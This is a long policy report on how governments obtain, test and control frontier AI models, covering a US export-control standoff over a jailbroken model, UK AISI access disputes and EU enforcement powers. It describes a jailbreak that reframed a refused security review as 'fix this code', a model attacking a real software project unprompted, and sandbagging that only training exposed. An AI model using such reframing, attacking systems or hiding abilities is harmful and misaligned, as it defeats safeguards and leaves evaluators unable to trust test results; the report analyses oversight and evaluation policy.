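The administration has since added other voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord promising internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from June, towards companies policing themselves. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents during training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response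 Practices*, these include notifying the government.

After a meeting with signers of the AI accord on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February. None of these steps specifies for developers which test result would lead the government to oppose a release.

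### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The government had told the company that the release would be the order's first test case, according to several people quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The framework did not exist yet. On the day of the release, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews.

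Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* recounts that Amazon told senior officials on Thursday evening and that the Commerce Department sent its letter by Friday evening. Officials also telephoned Anthropic on Friday, and someone close to the company told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

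On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday. AI Central reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, took over from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as lead negotiator, and that several reports credited him with moving the talks from politics to technical questions. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

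### What Amazon found

Anthropic says Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the White House's report on the jailbreak and gave more detail in an interview with The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026). She said the testers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they then took some further steps by hand. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for defence.

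Her view carries some weight because she had read the report, and she says Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the copy. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* similarly says that the abilities described in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

Administration officials feared something much worse, a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found one. If so, anyone with an account could have used abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any such abilities. This is the main factual dispute in the case, and neither Amazon nor the government has published the evidence that would settle it.

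Anthropic supports its denial with tests of other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, could write the same attack code. These tests assess marginal risk, and the Kimi K2.7 result is especially relevant because that model is Chinese. If the results are right, a Chinese intelligence service could already get what was in the Amazon report's examples from within China.

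The tests showed that Haiku 4.5 could match Fable 5 on Amazon's examples. They did not show what else the bypass would allow, because weak and strong models can both do easy tasks. A tester could find out by using the same technique on tasks that only the strongest models can do, such as a long attack on a simulated network. If Fable 5 refused or failed, Anthropic would have a much stronger case. If it succeeded, the officials' fear would have been justified even though the examples they saw were minor.

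CAISI was in a good position to run that test, and it may have done so. According to Anthropic, CAISI judged even the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed, to be extremely strong. But CAISI has not publicly confirmed this or explained how it reached its conclusion.

### What the Commerce Department said

The Commerce Department and other officials gave several reasons for the order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) is based on a copy of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. S&P Global (2026) covers testimony to a House committee by Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau.

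| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter of 12 June | A test showing that the models add to what those users already have |
| Users could get past Fable 5's safeguards | Officials, to Anthropic | A test showing that the bypass unlocks dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic was reckless in responding to the warning | A senior official, to Fox Business | A record of what officials told the company and what it replied |
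| The government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model | Kessler, in July | The evaluation itself |

Unlike the others, the accusation of recklessness concerns the company's conduct. It could still be relevant, because a government can reasonably be more lenient with a developer that starts fixing a problem within an hour than with one that dismisses it. But the two sides disagree about what happened. The official said Anthropic had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

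The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. AI Central reports that a federal judge had blocked the designation on the grounds that it punished the company for refusing. This is a reason to want better evidence than the department's assurance about the June letter, though it does not show that the letter had the same motive.

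Kessler gave the fullest official account of the decision. He told the committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He did not say what CAISI had found or when it had found it.

He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments examine the application. The department instead sent a letter telling one company that it needed a licence, a procedure that does not require the other departments' approval. This was faster, but officials with technical expertise in those departments were not guaranteed a chance to question the evidence.

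### Whether the order came before the evaluation

The dates support a common reading of the case, that the government acted first and evaluated afterwards. Officials sent the letter about a day after hearing from Amazon. The detailed review took place over the following two weeks, and at the end Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

But the government had probably done some testing before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to launch it. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, so Kessler's claim that an evaluation existed may be true. But if Reuters' source is right, that evaluation favoured the release and could hardly have been the reason for withdrawing the model three days later.

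A jailbreak that the first testers missed is new evidence, and can be grounds for reversing an earlier approval. The officials next needed a comparison with other models. Anthropic had claimed in its 12 June statement that publicly available models could find the same flaws without any bypass. CAISI could probably have checked this within a day or two, using Amazon's examples and a few rival models. There is no public sign that anyone in government did so before Lutnick sent the letter.

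The reading is largely right about this comparison, but not if it means that the government had never tested the model. A comparison might have prevented the order by showing that the bypass added nothing, or justified it if the testers had used the bypass on harder tasks and Fable 5 had completed them.

### The case for acting quickly

The officials had to decide on a Friday with incomplete information. Anthropic had warned that Mythos models were unusually good at hacking, and a credible technology company now said the public version's safeguards did not hold. CNAS reports that Anthropic's defences had survived 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak by January 2026, but that UK AISI developed a new jailbreaking technique the next month. A serious failure was therefore plausible, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor.

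When the developer hosts the model, it can easily restore access after a withdrawal, but the damage from an attack on a hospital is hard to undo. An example with invented numbers shows how this could justify a pause. Suppose officials thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the bypass unlocked Fable 5's full abilities. Each day online would cause a loss of 10 if it did, and each day offline would cause users a loss of 1 either way. The expected loss would be 2 a day with the model online and 1 a day with it offline, so switching it off would be the better choice.

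By the same numbers, uncertainty justifies a pause only while someone is working to reduce it. If a comparison test takes three days and finds that the bypass adds nothing, ending the pause then means a loss of 3. Keeping the model offline for all 18 days means a loss of 18, and the last 15 days prevent no harm. Some of the real delay may still have been useful, because Anthropic spent part of it training a new classifier with the government.

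### Whether the withdrawal fits the finding

Amazon had found a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. That is normally a reason to ask the developer for a repair and, if the fault is serious, to take the model offline until it is fixed. The fault had little bearing on Mythos 5, whose trusted users had never needed a jailbreak to use its cyber abilities, so Amazon's report did not make that model more dangerous than it had been on 9 June.

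Restricting foreigners' access was also a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same technique. It made more sense as protection against foreign intelligence services, but a narrower measure, such as a ban on access from certain countries, might have been enough for that. The letter covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access to the model, including American hospitals and banks.

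The legal basis was uncertain too. Reuters reports that the department was using for the first time a power over emerging technologies in a 2018 export control act. Export control experts told Reuters that users normally reach an AI model over the internet, which the existing regulations do not treat as an export. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court has decided the question.

Not all critics of the withdrawal opposed government control. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair process based on technical facts. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed but at least predictable.

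The withdrawal also changed what the June order means in practice. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Section 3 rules out a licensing requirement under the order, but the Commerce Department can still use export law. A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore risks export restrictions, and Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

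The government got better access to evidence from Anthropic on 30 June, when the company promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. If CAISI or the NSA receives the next model early enough, its testers could do the comparison before the launch. The government could have asked for this on 2 June without switching anything off.

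### Britain's delayed law

The British government has its own institute's results and has published many of them, but it has not decided what to do with them in law.

In its June 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election, the government said in the King's Speech in July only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill in 2025 would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding.

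The UK government did not introduce its planned frontier AI bill. In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the new Trump administration and worried that it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June 2025, the paper reported a further delay of at least a year because ministers now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The government's September 2026 AI update listed no frontier AI bill.

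None of these reported reasons was that the tests had shown less danger than ministers expected. By UK AISI's measurements, the danger had grown. The slower of the institute's two estimates was that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. At that rate, it would have grown about tenfold in the roughly 27 months between the King's Speech and October 2026.

Some of the reasons for waiting are reasonable. Britain would be regulating companies based mostly in the United States, and a law might have made them less willing to let UK AISI test their models. A bill written around the tests of 2024 would also have needed revision within a year, because the best models soon passed them. But Parliament could have let ministers update the tests, and a duty to report incidents does not depend on any test.

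*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the UK government as still struggling, by October 2026, to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Test results can help ministers decide which risks to address by showing which abilities are growing fastest. But they cannot determine how much commercial harm a government should accept to reduce a risk, and ministers with the same results may reasonably disagree about that.

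The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the latest position in a speech on 12 October. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that he called a major cyber attack on Britain like the recent Australian breach "likely, if not inevitable", and said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the official announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government says it is "examining" stronger legal protections.

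The UK government's plans for defence were more definite. Two pilot schemes had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers promised to extend the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that a separate monitoring service had helped cut the time to repair known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These measures fit UK AISI's findings well, because faster repairs make weakly defended networks harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses.

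The legal plans centre on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. Narayan said changes to the bill would help identify serious AI incidents and near misses and ensure that someone could review them properly. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

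Polo also noted that a reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services, the likely victims of an attack. The incidents of 2026 suggest this would be a mistake, because a British hospital or water company might not notice a break-in any sooner than the Australian government did.

Narayan also told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though he had no power to stop them.

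## Access to models and the legal power to demand it

The AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it. In September 2026, two of the companies it relies on most reportedly stopped sharing their newest models with it at the American government's request. How much this hurt the institute depends on the kind of access it lost and when it would have had that access.

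### What a tester can learn from each kind of access

Anyone can test a released product by opening an account. This lets them attack the safeguards as a criminal would, but not find out what the model could do without them. The company may also ban the account for misuse during the test, and it can usually see every prompt, including tasks that an institute wants to keep secret.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can conclude |
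|---|---|---|
| Released product | Attack the safeguards as a user would | How hard the public version is to misuse |
| Version without safeguards | Set dangerous tasks that the public version refuses | What an attacker would gain from a successful jailbreak |
| Internal reasoning | Read what the model wrote before it acted | Whether a failure looks like a mistake or a choice |
| Weights, or permission to train the model | Retrain the model and examine its internal activity | Whether it hides abilities, and how easily users could remove its safeguards |
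| Technical documents | Compare versions and read the company's own results | Whether the tested model is the one on sale |

Companies often show customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. AISI needed the full text to study why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July. The model's actions would look the same whether it mistook its target for a simulation or recognized it as real.

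Permission to train a model matters most when testers suspect sandbagging, because training was what revealed the hidden abilities in UK AISI's auditing game. The developer can run this training on its own computers to the institute's instructions, so the institute doesn't need its own copy of the weights, which could be stolen.

Access to a developer's documents can prevent basic errors in testing. A record of each version's settings might have exposed the configuration fault in AISI's copy of GPT-5.5 sooner. Documents can also show whether the developer trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. If it did, testers should trust that reasoning less.

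### When the tester gets the model

In a hypothetical schedule, a company finishes training a model at the end of April, its staff start using it on 1 May, and it goes on sale on 1 August. An institute that gets the model on 11 July has three weeks before release to find a jailbreak and perhaps test the fix. But by then the company will have been using the model internally for ten weeks, and decisions about its training will have been made long before.

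To advise on internal use, the institute would need the model in April. To advise on training, it would have to test checkpoints, the unfinished versions that developers save during training. These tests can underestimate what the finished model can do, because later training often improves its use of tools. Early tests also can't replace late ones, because the developer may not have built the public safeguards yet. An institute that wants to inform all three decisions needs access at several points.

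According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety. A government tester with early access, working inside the company during those weeks, could tell officials whether the work had succeeded, so they would not have to rely on the company's account.

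Amodei had proposed something close to this in September. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises his plan to give outside evaluators permanent access so they can verify safety measures. The evaluators would then not have to negotiate access to each model. Elon Musk suggested instead that competing companies test one another's models before release. They have the expertise, but each would gain if a rival's release were delayed.

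### How voluntary access held up in Britain

The voluntary arrangement seemed to be working well until the autumn. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report, calls this the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Similar organisations in the United States had received the model. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

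AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote about the matter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". So Anthropic had not singled out AISI. De Zoete also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports his assurance that AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

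Testing one model at each new level of ability is reasonable if the aim is to warn defenders, because it shows roughly what attackers will soon have. It works poorly for assessing safeguards, which differ greatly between companies, and unprompted behaviour. For example, AISI's tests of Astra could not show whether Mythos 5.1 was still as prone to attacking strangers as Mythos 5 had been in July.

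On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the US government must have either reviewed Astra before AISI's early test or made an exception for it.

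The official also gave another reason, to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. This is a sensible reason to delay a release to foreign companies, but a much weaker one for delaying access for an allied government's testers, who would be looking for faults that the Americans also want to fix.

No published order supports the claim, made in some later accounts, that the request was a ban. ITPro could not get either company to confirm the request. But the companies had seen the Commerce Department use export law against Anthropic in June, so they had good reason to treat a White House request as more than a suggestion.

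The companies had already launched the September models, so AISI could presumably have tested the public versions as a customer. It would then mainly have lost access to the versions without safeguards and the chance to get faults fixed before launch. But AISI could not buy access to Mythos 5.1.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's story on 24 September and a Telegraph story on 11 October about a change of mind at the White House. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 under the same policy, the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

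On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* describes this as a reversal that followed lobbying by Narayan. He did not name the other models, and no one has publicly confirmed that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The institute's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, suggest that its work with OpenAI had recovered.

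Asked about access, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

Other governments have had similar trouble. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported in May that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to Mythos, but that OpenAI had said it would let the EU use its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. A country's access to the strongest models may therefore depend as much on its relations with the US government as on the quality of its testers.

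### Proposals for a British power

British ministers had no legal power to demand the models in September, and politicians were already asking whether they should have it. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Replying to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

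On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and people disagree about how much power it would give ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives it a very broad reading, in which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the bill's scope if an energy company or data centre used its model.

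Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower clause, which lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He thinks the bill does too little, so he has little reason to overstate what the clause does. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* also presents the amendment as a way to learn from incidents, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

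The two readings would have very different effects on a developer whose agent had broken into a hospital. But both apply to an incident or to a model that an essential service already uses, and neither clearly entitles AISI to receive a new model before its release.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, goes much further. It lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

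The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, stop a deployment and suspend a service. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks to accept.

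The government has so far continued to ask developers for access to their models. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage their risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents AISI's evaluations as an offer of support to companies, not a requirement.

### The European Union's powers

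The EU already has the kind of power the British committee wants. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it made its first binding requests that month. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

Suppose the Commission's AI Office suspects that a new model helps novices plan biological attacks. It can start by talking informally with the developer. Under Article 91, the Commission can then request the technical documents that the Act requires the developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

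If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

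Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if the evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If the developer offers a suitable remedy during the discussions, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 101 allows fines at every stage. A developer that refuses to provide information or access can face the same maximum fine as one that ignores an order to fix its model. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €100 million.

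These powers work much better for a model already on sale in Europe than for one still in development. The Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, and it largely exempts research and testing before that. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so the Commission might have had no clear right to demand it. The developer also gets reasons, deadlines and a chance to respond, so the procedure could rarely be completed between a warning on Thursday and a launch on Monday.

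*How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, April 2026) suggested combining British testing expertise with European enforcement. The Commission's right to appoint outside experts might allow this. AISI would first have to count as independent under the Commission's rules, and British ministers would have to accept that AISI's findings could lead to fines for companies whose cooperation it needs in Britain.

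### American state laws and federal promises

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on auditing or reporting by frontier developers. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new model when they deploy it. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

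That last duty is unusual because it gives a government some information about models that the company does not sell. But the company writes the summary, and the state has no right to test the models to check it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the fines available in Europe.

California also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's definition of such an incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a usual deadline of 72 hours. Illinois provides for outside audits, which could reveal that a company has broken its own safety framework but don't give government testers access to the model.

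The signatories of the White House accord of 29 September also promise outside audits, but one that refused an audit would break no law. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has less reason to demand a version of the model without safeguards than an institute that doesn't need the company's money.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to close or rename the centre. But writing the centre into law would not by itself give it a legal right to test models. To make access compulsory, Congress would have to specify which models developers must provide, in what form and how long before release.

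The federal government can already obtain more access than these laws suggest. On the day the Commerce Department lifted the June export controls, Anthropic promised the government early access to new models. A British minister with the same testing team but no comparable threat to make has to rely on companies' goodwill.

### Whether access should be compulsory

Speed is the best argument for voluntary access. Farrell notes that AISI published its tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the government wrote to business leaders two days later. Under the European procedure, officials might still have been discussing the scope of their first request by then.

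Companies may also be more open with a tester they have chosen to work with. They have given AISI versions of their models without safeguards and lists of forbidden requests to test, and their engineers have reproduced its attacks. If the law compelled them to cooperate, their lawyers might hand over only what it required and advise the engineers to volunteer nothing, including concerns they would otherwise have mentioned informally.

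Developers have also said they would respond to evidence. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports how the two companies' representatives told the Commons business committee they would handle a warning from AISI or the intelligence services. OpenAI said it could pause training or deployment, or decide not to release the model. Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if the evidence of danger was convincing. Both warned that they do not always control models running on other companies' computers.

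These promises are worth having, but they help only once AISI has evidence, and it can't gather evidence on a model it hasn't received. The company would also decide whether the evidence was convincing, whereas a regulator with the power to suspend a model would not need the company to agree.

The main objection to voluntary access is that a company can withdraw it when it matters most. If companies withheld the models that worried them, AISI would test fewer models, and its published results would make the field look safer than it was. Withholding models at random would not create this bias. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because it was worried about the model, but a voluntary system cannot stop a company from doing so.

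The September dispute shows one weakness of compelling access by law. A British law would have forced Anthropic and OpenAI, both American companies, to choose between complying with it and complying with a request from the White House. They might have delayed their British launches instead. Britain's leverage comes mainly from its market, so it is weakest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could buy.

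Smith worries about such delays, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The difference between Britain and the EU is modest, and compulsory testing of frontier models can't explain the British figure, because Britain had none. But a delay still does harm when, for example, a hospital gets a useful model two months late.

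On 10 November, Australia's government announced that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluation of their models as a condition of operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is not yet a draft bill, a starting date or a definition precise enough to identify which companies the law would cover. Depending on the drafting, evaluators could get anything from an ordinary user account to the full model weights.

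The best arrangement for Britain is probably voluntary access with a legal power in reserve. AISI would keep working with companies as it does now, and a separate regulator could make testing a condition of sale if a company refused access. The EU's procedure similarly allows a discussion before any formal demand. The law would have to specify the form of access and the minimum time for testing, because otherwise a company could comply by handing over the public version of its model the day before launch.

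The law would also have to specify what AISI tells the regulator. Companies would be as guarded with AISI's testers as with the regulator if AISI passed on everything, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator could learn of a dangerous model after the public did. One solution would be a short list, agreed in advance, of findings that AISI must pass on, such as a universal jailbreak that still works after the developer has tried to fix it. AISI could then report ordinary faults only to the developer.

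## Independence, capacity and publication

An institute that has obtained a new model must still be free to report what it finds and able to finish its work in time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the testers can follow their own judgement on methods and results, and can publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever provides their computers, data and money. The testers must also be able to repeat their tests and continue when the next model appears. UK AISI has its own budget and staff but relies on developers for unreleased models, so by this definition it is only partly independent.

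### Who influences a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses which risks to test for. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explains that it looks for risks that could do the most harm and for fields where the government has special expertise, such as national security. Developers still have some influence because they decide which version of a model to hand over and when. OpenAI also supplied the malicious requests for AISI's cyber safeguard test of GPT-5.5. Using the company's list makes sense for checking whether a model follows the company's policy. But the model might refuse everything on the list and comply with a malicious request that the company left out, so testers should add their own.

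AISI keeps some details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot game its tests, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Keeping them confidential is hard when the model runs on the developer's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect testers' information.

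A developer might also influence what the institute publishes. A developer that reads a draft can correct errors and point out details that would help attackers. If it could also block publication, the public would see only the results the developer was willing to accept. AISI has published some unwelcome findings, including the attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July, so developers evidently cannot block everything. But outsiders would not know about a finding that a developer did block. Institutes should therefore publish the publication terms of their agreements with developers.

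Governments can suppress results too, as when American officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model reviews.

Institutes need people who know how frontier models work, and many of those people have worked for the companies that build them. The AI Security Institute advertises on its website that it has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some people also move from institutes to industry. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* mentions someone who helped set up the institute and is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. A former employee may know a company's weaknesses but may also have friends there or own its shares. A tester who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to embarrass it. An institute can reduce these conflicts by making testers sell their shares and keeping them off tests of a recent employer's models. It could also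 make them wait before joining a company whose models they have tested, though that would put off some applicants.

Research agreements create a similar conflict for the institute as a whole. AISI tests Google DeepMind's Gemini models and expanded its research partnership with the company in December 2025. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* records that the Canadian institute has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer. Joint research can teach testers a great deal, but it gives the institute more to lose if it offends the company. Adan and colleagues point out that researchers who rely on a company's resources may avoid findings that could endanger their access, even if the company never asks them to.

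The parent ministry may also have conflicting goals. AISI is part of Britain's technology ministry, and ministers reportedly delayed a law on frontier AI partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, notes that the EU's AI Office and Singapore's institute also have to promote innovation and the use of AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to play a more commercial role by helping British firms that sell AI testing, an industry the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They accept that this would require a wider mandate. It would also give AISI an interest in the success of some firms whose work it should be judging.

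### The critics' case and the institutes' reply

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the most detailed case against the voluntary system in 2024. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. They concluded in *Under the radar?* (2024) that tests of models are useful but cannot show on their own that products built on those models are safe.

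The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) applies this research to the British institute (AISI). Many of the evaluators interviewed thought that current tests served companies better than the public, because companies prefer to measure performance and faults that would damage their reputation. The article also cites press reports that three of the four leading developers had not given AISI early access to their latest models. When AISI had access, it could usually send prompts to a model but not examine its training data. The article calls for legal powers to demand access to models and to block dangerous releases.

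AISI replies that it can make systems safer by being a "constructive partner" to developers. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed in time. A critic without access could not have done this. AISI's good relations with developers also seem to depend partly on the quality of its work, since some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they worked with AISI because it was the best at testing.

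The GPT-5 case strongly supports cooperation, but it does not resolve the critics' concern about power. OpenAI was willing to repair the faults. If it had refused to delay an important launch for repairs, AISI could not have stopped the release. According to CEPA, the Ada Lovelace Institute has since called AISI's work "world-leading". This is compatible with its earlier criticism, because AISI can be excellent at finding faults and still have no power to make companies fix them.

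### Testing several models in a few weeks

In 2024, AISI planned to test models in stages. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they produced a worrying result, staff would spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as developing new attacks on the safeguards. A large jump in ability would lead to several more weeks of expert testing, and perhaps a trial with human participants.

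If "several weeks" means three, a model that went through all the stages in turn would need at least five weeks, but the American executive order of June 2026 allows 30 days. Unless testers ran the stages at the same time, the most worrying models would therefore be the least likely to be fully examined before release. AISI also did not know how often the quick tests would miss a model that needed closer study.

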